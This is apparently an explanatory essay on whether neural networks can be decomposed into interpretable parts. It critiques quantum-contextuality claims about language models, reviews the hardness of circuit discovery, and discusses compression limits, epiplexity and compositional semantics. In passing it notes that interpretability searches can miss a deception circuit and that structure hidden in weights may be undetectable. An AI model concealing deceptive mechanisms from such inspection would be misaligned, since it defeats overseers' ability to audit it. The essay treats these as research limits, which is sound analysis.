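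The team states its view in the mathematics of quantum mechanics. An expression is an arrow ψ of length 1 in an abstract space. An interpreter brings a set of axes e₁, e₂, … at right angles to one another, one for each possible reading, and the probability of reading i is

P(i) = |⟨eᵢ|ψ⟩|²,

the squared length of the arrow's shadow on that axis. If ψ lies halfway between the axes for "animal" and "baseball bat", each reading has a probability of one half. Another interpreter may bring axes that point in other directions. The order of two interpretations can then affect the results, and the expression generally can't have definite values for both beforehand. The team does not claim that brains or language models are quantum devices, only that this mathematics describes how they interpret language.

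An ordinary list of readings with probabilities would also give "bat" a one-half chance of being an animal, so ambiguity alone doesn't favour the quantum description. The team needs a result that no such list could produce.

### Context-sensitivity and contextuality

The argument relies on a distinction between context-sensitivity and contextuality. Peter Bruza and colleagues, who study how people judge faces, drew the distinction, and *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* adopts it. An example of context-sensitivity is that the word "cave" earlier in a sentence makes the animal reading of "bat" more likely. Contextuality is a stronger property. A judgement is contextual if no set of values fixed in advance could reproduce the results found in every context. Bruza's team takes this to mean that the judged property had no definite value before the judgement.

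Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, give an example with three yes-or-no questions: whether a person likes chocolate, fears pain, and sees a dentist regularly. Each person answers only two of them. Suppose that half the answers to each question are "yes", whichever question it is paired with, but that nobody gives the same answer to both questions. The totals for each question then show no dependence on context. Yet no one could have three answers ready in advance that fit this pattern, because at least two of any three yes-or-no answers must be the same. The answer to at least one question must therefore depend on which other question is asked with it.

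### Why fixed values cannot exceed 2

Agostino's team uses a test with four settings instead of three questions. The test is called CHSH, after the initials of John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who devised it in 1969 from a theorem that John Bell had proved five years earlier. *The Bell Experiment, Monadically* (2026) points out that the test can be described without any physics.

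Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms. Alice receives one of two questions, A or A′, and Bob receives B or B′. Every answer is +1 or −1. Suppose that all the answers are fixed in advance: a and a′ for Alice, b and b′ for Bob. Then consider

ab − ab′ + a′b + a′b′ = a(b − b′) + a′(b + b′).

If b and b′ are equal, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. If they differ, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. Either way, the whole expression is +2 or −2.

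In a real experiment, each round asks only one question of each person, so the experimenter estimates the four products from different rounds. Writing E(A, B) for the average product of the answers to A and B, the test statistic is

S = E(A, B) − E(A, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A′, B′).

The fixed answers may change from round to round, and Alice and Bob may coordinate them beforehand. But an average of numbers that are all +2 or −2 must lie between −2 and +2, so S must too, apart from sampling error.

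The derivation requires that neither Alice's nor Bob's answer depends on the question the other receives, and that the questions are chosen independently of the prepared answers. If Bob can find out Alice's question, he can raise S to 4, its largest possible value, by answering −1 when the questions are A and B′, while all the other answers are +1. Physicists call this dependence signalling when it changes how often one side gives each answer. With quantum particles, S can exceed 2 without signalling, but only up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

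### Surgeons, bus drivers and bats

The team's experiments replace Alice and Bob with copies of language models, and the questions with short personas assigned to the models, such as a foreign surgeon (A), a bus driver (A′), a sales executive (B) or someone haunted by past mistakes (B′). The team gives each model a sentence containing two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat", and prompts it to interpret both. Another model call matches each interpretation to one of the word's two most common meanings, scored as +1 and −1.

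The 2025 experiment used models picked at random from several companies' products. Two runs of only five trials each gave S values of 2.8 and 1.2, and a run of fifty gave 2.33. The longest run, with 200 trials, gave 1.83, within the classical limit.

*The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* reports a much larger experiment, with thirty-two models and about 32,700 trials. The researchers used five word pairs and three sentence templates, and swapped the order of the words in some trials. For most models, they also varied three settings that control how randomly a model chooses its next word, with ten trials per configuration. S exceeded 2 in 577 of the 1,621 configurations with valid results (35.6%). S ranged from about 0.3 to 4.0, and every model's distribution peaked near 2.

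The team concludes that no assignment of fixed meanings to a model's internal states can reproduce such results. It suggests that a model's distribution of S may even limit how much of the model's interpretive behaviour a mechanistic account can capture. If so, the usual interpretability methods would fail, and better tools could not fix the problem.

The values above 2.83 are awkward for the claim that quantum logic describes interpretation better than classical probability does, since quantum particles cannot produce them. The team replies that the quantum limit doesn't apply to contextuality on the observer's side, but the theory then allows every value up to 4, so no result could count against it. The team also says that the extreme values came mainly from smaller models and may reflect overfitting.

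The spread of S also barely correlated with models' scores on tests of knowledge, hallucination and nonsense detection (−0.27 to +0.26). The team takes this as a sign that S measures something those tests miss, but a statistic that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly with them.

### Values above 2 from separate computers

A more basic problem with the experiment's design is that the four model instances in a trial share no state. The instance playing the surgeon gets no information about the other personas in use, so its answer depends only on its own persona, the sentence, its weights and the random numbers it uses to choose words. Under these conditions, S cannot exceed 2, Bell's limit, in the long run. Separate computers that exchange no messages are a standard example of a system that stays within this limit. A reliable value above 2 would therefore suggest a hidden connection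 between the instances or a problem with the calculation, not contextuality.

Sampling error is one possible explanation. Suppose the researchers had estimated each of the four averages from ten separate trials. If the true averages each had a magnitude of 0.5, with the signs that make S equal to 2, the typical error in S would be about 0.55, and about half of such experiments would give an S above 2 by chance.

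But the experiment collects all four answers in every trial, so a plain average can't exceed the limit, even by chance. The CHSH expression is +2 or −2 for any four numbers that are each +1 or −1, wherever they come from. Each instance interprets two words, so a trial's score is the mean of two such expressions, which is −2, 0 or +2. A value like 2.33 can arise only if the calculation involves something else, for example if the four averages cover different sets of trials. The sample code in the documentation for the team's software, Agostino's *Quantum Semantic Toolkit (QSTK)*, keeps a trial only if it has all four answers.

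In the 2026 experiment, the researchers rescaled the four products from each trial into an arrow of length 1 and combined the arrows in a density matrix, a table that physicists use to describe mixtures of quantum states. They then obtained the four averages by applying operators to the matrix instead of taking plain averages of the products. The paper does not define these operators.

One simple choice of operators shows how much S could depend on this step. Suppose each operator picks out the diagonal entry for its pair of personas and multiplies it by 4, as in the paper's formula. Diagonal entries are averages of squares, so they lose the signs of the products. Two personas that always disagree therefore score the same as two that always agree. The four averages add up to 4, so S equals 4 − 2E(A, B′). S centres on 2 when the four pairs behave alike, and it reaches 4 when the product for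 A and B′ is always zero. A product is zero whenever two instances agree about one word and disagree about the other. Under this rule, if instances chose meanings by tossing coins, S would exceed 2 in roughly 43% of batches of ten trials.

The published results have the same centre and the same maximum. Other calculations could produce that pattern too, so the match does not establish how the results arose. But it does show that the 35.6% figure cannot support a conclusion about meaning without a control in which the answers are random.

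### Correcting for direct influence

In most experiments on language, one person or model sees both settings at once, so the experiments lack the separation that the CHSH test requires. *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* acknowledges that a value above 2 might therefore come from the settings' direct influence on the answers rather than from contextuality.

The psychologist Ehtibar Dzhafarov and colleagues developed a method for separating the two, called Contextuality-by-Default. It treats answers to the same question in different contexts as different variables. It then calculates how similar two such variables could be, given how often each answer occurs in each context. If all the results can fit together with every such pair as similar as possible, direct influences are sufficient to account for the system, according to *On Contextuality in Behavioral Data*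 (2015). The method counts as contextuality only what direct influences leave unexplained.

For an experiment with four settings, this comes down to a short formula. Let Δ be the total amount by which the average answer to each question shifts when its companion changes. The results are contextual only if

S − 2 − Δ > 0,

where S is the largest value obtainable by moving the minus sign or reversing all the signs. In the case where Bob cheats, S is 4. His answer to B′ averages −1 with A and +1 with A′, so Δ is 2 and the result is exactly 0. Direct influence explains everything. Since S can't exceed 4, a Δ of 2 or more rules out contextuality altogether.

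In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on ChatGPT and Gemini that members of the group had run with 81 people. Participants chose a good example of "The Animal Acts" from four options, which each time combined two animals with two sounds. The animals were either horse and bear or tiger and cat, and the sounds were either growls and whinnies or snorts and meows. The published choice frequencies are detailed enough to apply Dzhafarov's correction.

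| | S | Δ | S − 2 − Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 | 3.78 | −3.36 |
| ChatGPT, asked to be imaginative | 2.25 | 3.75 | −3.51 |

Neither result is close to contextual. People chose the tiger 86% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but only 23% when they were snorts and meows, because cats meow and tigers don't. A plainer prompt raised ChatGPT's S to 3.09, but the shifts in that run add up to more than 4. When the researchers led each model through the questions in a single conversation, S reached 4.

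Aerts and colleagues reply that the ban on signalling matters in physics because the particles are far apart, whereas their study concerns how meaning is organised in a shared space of concepts. They say that words behave differently in combination than in isolation. That is true, but a compositional account can allow for this with a rule that favours animals and sounds that go together. Sienicki (2026), commenting on the study, recommends presenting the results as context-dependence in responses, not as entanglement. A test closer to Bell's would need isolated instances, randomly chosen settings, repeated trials and estimates of uncertainty.

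Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, had already applied the correction to the data from people and to many other datasets. One dataset came from an experiment by Bruza and colleagues on 23 ambiguous phrases such as "apple chip", which can mean a snack or a computer part. Participants first saw words such as "banana" or "circuit" that nudged them towards one reading. The values for all 23 phrases were negative, ranging from −2.88 to −0.42. Opinion polls that asked two questions in both orders showed no good evidence of contextuality either, although the order often changed the answers.

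The 2026 experiment also found that swapping the order of "bank" and "bat" often changed which meaning a model chose, sometimes shifting the probability of a reading by more than 0.5. Agostino's team considers this consistent with quantum observables whose order matters. But the swapped sentence is a different input, and the polls show that order can affect answers without any contextuality.

Dzhafarov's group suspected that human behaviour might never be contextual, but in a series of crowdsourced experiments on simple choices, Basieva and colleagues later found contextuality that survived the correction. They warn against treating it as strange, because ordinary psychological models can produce it, and they mention one simple model that predicts only contextual behaviour.

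### An apple, a strawberry and BERT

*Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2024), the largest study of contextuality in a language model, takes signalling into account from the start. It uses BERT, an older model that predicts missing words, and sets of three short texts about two things, such as an apple and a strawberry. One text says that the red one is also the round one, another that the round one is also the sweet one, and the third that the sweet one and the red one are different. BERT fills in which fruit each text means. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield generated almost 52 million of these sets from nouns and adjectives in the Simple English Wikipedia.

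The three texts in a set cannot all be true of the same two fruits. They have the same structure as the questions about chocolate, pain and dentists. The contradiction comes from the researchers' wording, because "the same one" and "the other one" fix the correlations regardless of what BERT predicts. BERT supplies only the probability of "apple" rather than "strawberry" in each text.

Lo and colleagues corrected for signalling in two ways, with very different results. Under Contextuality-by-Default, a set of texts is contextual if Δ is below 2, and 36,938,948 sets, or 71%, met this criterion. If BERT answers "apple" with certainty every time, Δ is exactly 2. The apple is the red one in the first text, but in the last text the apple is the sweet one and the strawberry has to be red. If BERT answers "apple" with a probability of 99% every time, Δ falls to 1.96 and the set counts as contextual.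 Δ is close to 2 for most of the sets, so the 71% figure largely reflects BERT picking the same noun three times with slightly less than certainty.

The other correction compares the degree of contextuality with the signalling fraction, the smallest share of the results that one has to attribute to signalling. For these texts, a set passes only if that fraction is below one sixth, so BERT must give each noun a probability between about 42% and 58% in all three texts. Only 77,118 sets, or 0.15%, passed. The share rose to 0.5% among the most similar pairs of nouns, for which BERT's probabilities are closer to even. Choosing between the nouns by tossing a fair coin would always pass, so the study shows how often BERT gives two nouns nearly equal probabilities in texts that are contradictory by design. It gives little reason to think that BERT's representations lack definite content.

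### From outputs to internals

Suppose a better experiment found true contextuality in a language model's answers, with a proper control and no direct influence. It still wouldn't follow that the model has no parts with stable roles. A very small program shows why. It reads both settings and does three things:

1. It tosses a coin to get c, which is +1 or −1.
2. It sets d to −1 if the settings are A and B′, and to +1 otherwise.
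3. It outputs c as Alice's answer and c × d as Bob's.

Each answer is +1 half the time in every context, so Δ is 0. The product of the answers is d, so S is 4. The program's behaviour is as contextual as possible, and no set of answers fixed in advance could reproduce it. Yet the program has parts, each part follows the same rule in every context, and together the rules explain everything the program does. This is possible because one part takes the context as input.

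When one language model reads a whole prompt, its attention heads can also carry information about the persona to the position of the word "bat". An activation there may differ between the surgeon and the bus driver even though the same rule produces it, just as the hidden units in the exclusive-or network followed fixed rules while each input's effect varied. A circuit describes the rules for producing answers, and those rules can be the same in every context even when a CHSH violation shows that the answers depend on context.

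Language models also differ from quantum particles. A physicist cannot make two incompatible measurements on the same particle in the same state, but a researcher with a model's weights can save its state and random numbers, run it as the surgeon, and then run it again from the same point as the bus driver. All four answers exist together and can be written in one table. Every activation has a definite value, which the researcher can record without disturbing it.

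An S below 2 doesn't show that a model has useful parts, either. A model that had memorised a separate answer for every combination of persona and sentence would have no useful parts, but its S could still be below 2.

### The best reply

Agostino's fullest answer is in *Phase-Associative Memory* (Vishwakarma and Agostino, 2026), a paper on a new kind of language model. Vishwakarma and Agostino argue that Bell's theorem was designed to distinguish a decomposition that nobody has found yet from one that cannot exist. They think interpretability's difficulties look structural: dictionaries reconstruct activations poorly, and features interfere with one another when researchers use them to steer a model. If these difficulties are structural, more effort on the same methods will not remove them.

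They also say that the contextuality is inside the models as well as in their outputs, and cite the 77,000 cases from BERT as examples of the internal kind. But those cases come from BERT's output probabilities. Lo and colleagues did derive a link to BERT's internal representations, which is that BERT tends to give two nouns similar probabilities when their embeddings are close together. But the distance between embeddings explained less than 1% of the variation in the signalling fraction across the full dataset, and about 8% among similar nouns.

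They also suggest that today's language models may reproduce non-classical correlations the way an ordinary computer simulates a quantum system, by using enough parameters. This weakens the case against decomposition, because such a simulation is an ordinary program. Its variables have definite values and its instructions do the same thing every time, even if none of them corresponds to a property of the simulated particle.

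This suggests a narrower version of their argument, which doesn't depend on the Bell tests. A network's parts might follow fixed rules without having fixed meanings. A researcher could state exactly how a direction's value depends on the prompt and how it affects later layers, and still find that no label such as "bat, the animal" was true of it in every prompt. Labels would then have to mention context, as in "the animal reading, when the persona is a zookeeper", and a description made of such labels might grow too long to be useful. Researchers can investigate whether this happens in real networks by intervening on activations across many prompts. The CHSH statistic can't settle the question because it is calculated only from the final answers.

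## The case that decomposition asks too much of bounded investigators

Even if a network's parts have fixed roles, researchers have to find those roles with limited time, computing power and attention. They may not be able to, because parts can combine in too many ways to check, there may be no fast way to find a circuit, and a large network may contain more information than a short explanation can convey.

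### Checking every combination

If a researcher can switch each of a network's n parts on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible settings. Without further assumptions, the researcher can be certain of a part's effect only by testing it in every setting of the others. The table assumes a thousand runs per second on a single prompt.

| Parts | Settings | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
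| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 million years |

Faster computers hardly help, since a thousandfold speed-up allows only ten more parts.

Investigators need far fewer runs if only small groups of parts interact. Suppose a network has 100 parts, and its output is a sum of effects from single parts and from pairs. One run with every part on, 100 runs with one part off and 4,950 runs with two parts off are then enough to predict the output for every other combination of parts on and off. That makes 5,051 runs instead of about 10³⁰. If groups of three can also have joint effects, the total rises to 166,751.

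A network's output can depend on all its inputs at once even when each part interacts with very few others. For example, an exclusive-or with 100 inputs outputs 1 if an odd number of them are on. The effect of each input depends on all the others, and a rule fitted to single inputs and pairs fails once three are on. But a chain of 99 two-input gates can compute this function. Each gate has a table of four rows, so a researcher who can see the gates needs to check only 396 rows.

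So the 2ⁿ count shows how much work a good decomposition would save, and is not an argument against decomposition. The difficulty is finding the gates in a trained network, where a neuron often receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

### Searching for a circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard this search is in multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of neurons like the exclusive-or network. Language models contain blocks of the same kind.

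They turned researchers' questions into exact computational problems, which they call queries. In one query, the task is to find a sufficient circuit for a given network, input and number u. A sufficient circuit is a set of at most u neurons that produces the network's output on that input when all the other neurons are off. Checking every possible set is infeasible even in a small network, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from a thousand.

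Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². NP-hard problems have no such algorithm, on the standard assumption that the complexity classes P and NP differ. Most of the queries were NP-hard or similarly intractable.

| Query | What it asks for | Difficulty on given inputs |
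|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most u neurons that reproduce the output by themselves | Intractable |
| Ablation | At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable |
| Clamping | At most u neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | Intractable |
| Patching | At most k neurons whose activations, copied from one input, give other inputs the same output | Intractable |
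| Necessary circuit | At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | Intractable |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | Intractable in general, feasible if the set is small |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | A sufficient circuit of any size, and one neuron it cannot do without | Feasible |
| Gnostic neurons | At least k neurons that respond strongly to every input on one list and weakly to every input on another | Feasible |

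Restricting the problem doesn't help much, because finding a sufficient circuit stays intractable even when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. Approximation doesn't help much either. For the first five queries in the table, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the best size, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out three kinds of algorithm that are only probably fast or only usually right.

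A circuit that has to match the network on every possible input is harder still to find. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it on a single input, but even checking it across all inputs is intractable. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on one dataset often fail elsewhere. The single-input versions also have a practical advantage, because many can be translated into finding values that make a logical formula true, a problem for which programmers have built good solvers.

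### Circuits that are easy to find

The quasi-minimal query is feasible because a simple search solves it. If a researcher switches off a network's neurons one after another in a fixed order, at some point a single removal must break the behaviour, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't. The researcher can find such a removal among a million neurons in about 20 tests by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining interval. But the resulting circuit may include many neurons that do nothing.

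*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to distinguish four standards for a minimal circuit. The network's six components output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ means exclusive-or. The network combines these outputs by exclusive-or, and everything cancels except x₂.

| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six components |
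| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | Component 1 |

Components 2 and 3 are both x₁, so they cancel each other. Removing one of them breaks the three-part circuit, but removing both leaves component 1, which works alone. A researcher who tested the components only one at a time would conclude that all three were needed.

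Meeting a stronger standard takes more tests. In a network with 1,000 components, the halving search needs about ten tests, while an exhaustive search for a locally minimal circuit can need on the order of a million. The work is easier if adding components never breaks a working circuit. Every locally minimal circuit is then also subset-minimal, so testing single removals is enough to establish subset-minimality. The toy network lacks this property, since adding component 2 to component 1, which works alone, breaks the circuit.

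Hadad and colleagues also used software for verifying neural networks to prove that a circuit's output stays within a stated error of the full network's for every input in a small region around each test image. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could fail after tiny changes to the image. The proofs cover vision models much smaller than a large language model, but they show that researchers can sometimes get guarantees over infinitely many inputs without testing them one by one.

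### What worst-case hardness leaves open

An NP-hardness result means that no efficient algorithm works on every network, but training might still produce networks whose circuits simple search methods find easily. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't match the model. That evidence is suggestive at best, since poor methods would give the same results even on easy problems.

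The hardness results also apply to a stricter goal than most researchers have, because the circuit must match the network's output exactly. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out approximations only of the circuit's size and left approximate outputs to future work. So their results don't settle how hard it is to find a circuit that accounts for the output within a stated error.

The results matter most when a search fails. A search that isn't guaranteed to succeed can miss a circuit that exists, so failing to find a circuit for deception doesn't show that the model has none. The same is true of failing to find a feature for deception.

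### How many bits fix a meaning

In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, Agostino's team makes a different argument about limits. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. They extend this idea to meaning and ask how many bits it would take to single out what an author meant. A passage from James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* needs far more bits than a sentence about bringing a dog home from a shelter.

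In the team's illustration, each concept needs 5 bits and each pair of concepts needs 1 more, for the relation between them. An expression with N concepts then needs

K = 5N + N(N − 1)/2 bits.

If a reader gets each bit wrong 1% of the time, the chance of reading all K bits correctly is 0.99ᴷ. Ten concepts need 95 bits, and the reader gets all of them right about 38% of the time. Thirty concepts need 585 bits, and the chance falls to about 0.3%.

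The team's general formula also divides the probability by N! (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), without a clear justification. Even a reader who never made a mistake would then understand a two-concept expression only half the time, so it is better to leave out the N!.

Even without it, the model depends on doubtful assumptions, including that errors are independent. In practice, a reader gets many things right or wrong together, depending on whether they know the topic or mistake it. If the 585 bits came in 59 groups that were each entirely right or entirely wrong, with the same 1% error rate, the chance of a perfect reading would be about 55%.

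The model also leaves out redundancy. If a text conveyed every bit three times and the reader took the majority, the error rate per bit would fall from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of reading all 585 bits correctly would rise to 84%. Relations between concepts also constrain one another. For example, 30 events form 435 pairs, but about 108 bits are enough to specify the order of all 30, and therefore which event in each pair came first. A reader who gets one pair wrong can often notice that it contradicts the others.

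Most importantly, K grows only with the square of the number of concepts. A thousand concepts would need 504,500 bits, or about 63 kilobytes, which is very little for a computer. The model therefore shows that small errors accumulate, but it doesn't support the team's claim that interpretation is computationally intractable. The team also used the argument to explain an apparent plateau in language models' reasoning in early 2025, but models have since improved well beyond that level.

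The argument is weaker still when applied to a network's weights. A reader can't look up what Joyce intended, but Gauderis and colleagues note that a network's weights give the researcher an exact description of the system. A researcher who is unsure about a component can run the network again and correct their description of it. Researchers lack computing power and understanding, not information about the network. The arithmetic is still a useful warning for audits that depend on many labels. If 95 labels each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 38%.

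### A terabyte in a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce an advanced model's behaviour to a paragraph. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte. If someone could do it, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

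They also argue that compression removes the edge cases, where many of the risks are, and that even a partial explanation can take a lot of work. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, in which researchers spent months finding components involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

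Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a formal version of the compression objection. An explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must give a different output from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the same shortest program would compute both and their Kolmogorov complexity would be equal.

The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs an explanation must get wrong. An explanation that fails on one input in a million has a tiny average error, but its worst error can be as large as possible. That failure matters if it occurs on the one prompt that makes the model dangerous, but not if it is a harmless oddity. Rao also proves that explanations of a model's behaviour over a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of all its behaviour, so a researcher who wants to know how a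 model adds numbers doesn't need to summarise the whole model.

The size of a network's weights is also a poor guide to their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaZero learned from the rules of its games and a simple training algorithm, without any human games. In principle, a short program that included the random seed could regenerate all of its weights. But someone who read that program wouldn't learn why AlphaZero plays one move rather than another.

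Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying AI the way meteorologists study weather, starting with large-scale patterns instead of molecules. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, and that a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to use the smallest parts. An account of how the heart and lungs work together is as mechanistic as an account of their molecules. On this view, representation engineering is also a way of choosing parts, so the two sides disagree mainly about how finely to decompose a network.

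### Compositional sparsity

A more technical reply starts from the kinds of functions that computers can compute. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables, and if the number of these simpler functions grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs. The chain of exclusive-or gates is an example, since it handles 100 inputs with 99 functions of two variables.

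They prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. The proof has three steps:

1. If a computer can compute the function in polynomial time, a circuit of logic gates can compute it with a polynomial number of gates.
2. Any gate with many inputs can be replaced by a tree of two-input gates. An AND gate with 12 inputs, for example, becomes 11 smaller gates in four layers.
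3. The resulting circuit still has a polynomial number of gates, and each one depends on only two variables.

Deep networks can exploit this structure. To approximate a sparse function of d inputs with error ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters, while a deep network whose layers follow the function's structure needs on the order of dε⁻². With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the shallow network may need roughly ten billion parameters and the deep one roughly a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

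Gauderis and colleagues use this result to argue that the search for parts is feasible, because the wiring diagram of a good decomposition should grow only polynomially. But the theorem is too general to support much optimism about understanding. It also applies to encryption programs, and someone could check every gate of one without learning to read its messages. A polynomial number of gates can also be far too many for a person to read.

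The theorem also concerns the function, not the network that computes it, so a trained network might compute a sparse function in a tangled way. Danhofer and colleagues say it isn't clear when dense networks recover the sparse structure of their task, or which decomposition they learn when several are possible. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every sparse function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

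Some sparse functions are much easier to learn. If a function of n on-off inputs is a sum of s simple terms, the number of examples needed grows only as s²n. With ten terms and a thousand inputs, that is on the order of 100,000 examples, compared with about 10³⁰¹ possible input combinations. Learning is also easier when the examples include intermediate results, and interpretability researchers can record every activation between the input and the output. But they still have to work out which activations, or combinations of them, are the intermediate results that matter.

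### Larger budgets

AI agents can increase the amount of work an investigator can do. Cammarata has used them in his work on neurons, and they could take over much of the labour that made the Chinchilla study so slow. How much they help depends on the task. Researchers who could do a thousand times as much work could describe a thousand times as many neurons individually, or test all pairs among about 32 times as many. If they had to test every combination of parts, they could add only about ten parts to the number they could handle before.

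Agents may also find shortcuts that make exhaustive search unnecessary, which is a good reason not to treat worst-case results as predictions. Mathematicians prove difficult theorems even though no known method quickly finds every short proof, and a capable agent might similarly recognise a circuit without trying every alternative.

A larger budget doesn't make the explanation shorter. If agents produced an accurate million-page description of a large model, people would need other programs to search it and answer questions about it. People might then be able to predict and control the model without understanding it themselves, and they would have to trust those programs.

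### Epiplexity

Kolmogorov complexity assumes an observer with unlimited computing time, so it can't measure how much structure a limited investigator could find. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that can, called epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity").

Suppose an observer has to describe some data X using a program P that assigns a probability to each possible outcome and runs within a time limit T. The description has two parts, the program itself and the bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. The best program P* minimises the expected total

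|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the possible data. Epiplexity is the length of P*, and it measures the structure the observer can extract. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy. It measures what still looks random to that observer.

A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little entropy or epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts it. A sequence of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than guessing.

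The measure differs most from Kolmogorov complexity on pseudorandom numbers. Suppose a secure generator turns a secret 128-bit key into a million bits. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program containing the key can reproduce it. But an observer who lacks the key and is limited to polynomial time can't distinguish the output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such observers, the output of a secure generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. Similarly, if someone hid an encrypted table in a network's weights, a researcher might see every number in it and still find no structure.

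Limited computing power can also increase the structure an observer needs. The Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, follows a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited time could predict its future by applying those rules step by step. With limited time, the observer also needs to learn about larger patterns that aren't stated in the rules, such as gliders, which move across the grid. This is the best argument for decomposing a network whose weights are already known, because people need larger parts to reason about the network even though the weights determine everything it does.

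Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. Their simpler method adds up how far the network's prediction error is above its final value at each step of training. If the error falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over 1,000 tokens, the estimate is 1,000 bits. Their more rigorous method measures how far a student network's predictions differ from a teacher network's as the student learns. The simpler method usually gives larger values, but the two correlate well.

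Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity to compare training data, not explanations of networks. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that it could measure an explanation's complexity better than ordinary description length does, because people can do only a limited amount of computation. Nobody has yet shown that it tracks human understanding. Neural networks produce the estimates, so a high value means that a network can extract a lot of structure from the data, but a person might still be unable to understand that structure.

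## How theories of language make room for context

The meanings of words also change with context, and speakers have limited time to work them out. Semanticists, the linguists and philosophers who study meaning, faced these problems long before anyone tried to break neural networks into parts. Most kept compositionality but loosened it. Each way of loosening it either gives speakers more to learn or makes the principle rule out less.

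### Context as an input

"I conquered Gaul" is true if Caesar says it and false if Cicero does, although the words and grammar are the same. The philosopher David Kaplan handled such cases by splitting meaning into two levels, character and content. The character of "I" is a fixed rule, roughly "the person speaking", that everyone who knows English has learned. Its content on a particular occasion is the person who is speaking. In general, a character is a function that takes a context and returns a content.

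Compositionality can hold at both levels. Pagin and Westerståhl (2011), in *Compositionality*, write the version for contents as

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ), c) = G(m(e₁, c), …, m(eₖ, c)),

where c is the context. This loosening is cheap. Speakers learn one character per word, and G still sees only the contents of the parts, so context can affect a sentence only through its words.

Some sentences seem to break even this rule. "It rains" is about Paris when said in Paris and about London when said in London, but arguably neither "it" nor "rains" changes its content. Pagin and Westerståhl therefore describe a weaker version in which G takes c as an extra input, so the rule of combination can depend on the location. Speakers then have to know how each rule works in each context, and the formula doesn't limit how the rules can vary, so it would allow a language whose rules worked differently on Mondays.

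Charles Travis devised a harder case. Someone paints a brown maple leaf green and says "This leaf is green." The sentence seems true if the speaker is sorting leaves for decoration, and false if the speaker is identifying the tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several replies. One is that the sentence is true in both cases but misleading in the second. Another is that "green" depends on context much as "I" does. A third is that the words and grammar supply only part of what the speaker says, and the listener fills in the rest. This last reply preserves compositionality, but only for the part supplied by words and grammar, which may not be complete enough to be true or false.

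### Words that adjust to their neighbours

The content of "I" depends on who is speaking, but the meaning of many other words depends on the words next to them. In 1963 Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed that speakers carry a mental dictionary that lists each word's senses and what each sense can combine with. The Gradient's *How to Stop Worrying About Compositionality* illustrates the idea with "My restaurant's bill is large" and "My bird's bill is large". The neighbouring word determines which listed sense applies, so handling these cases requires only a longer dictionary.

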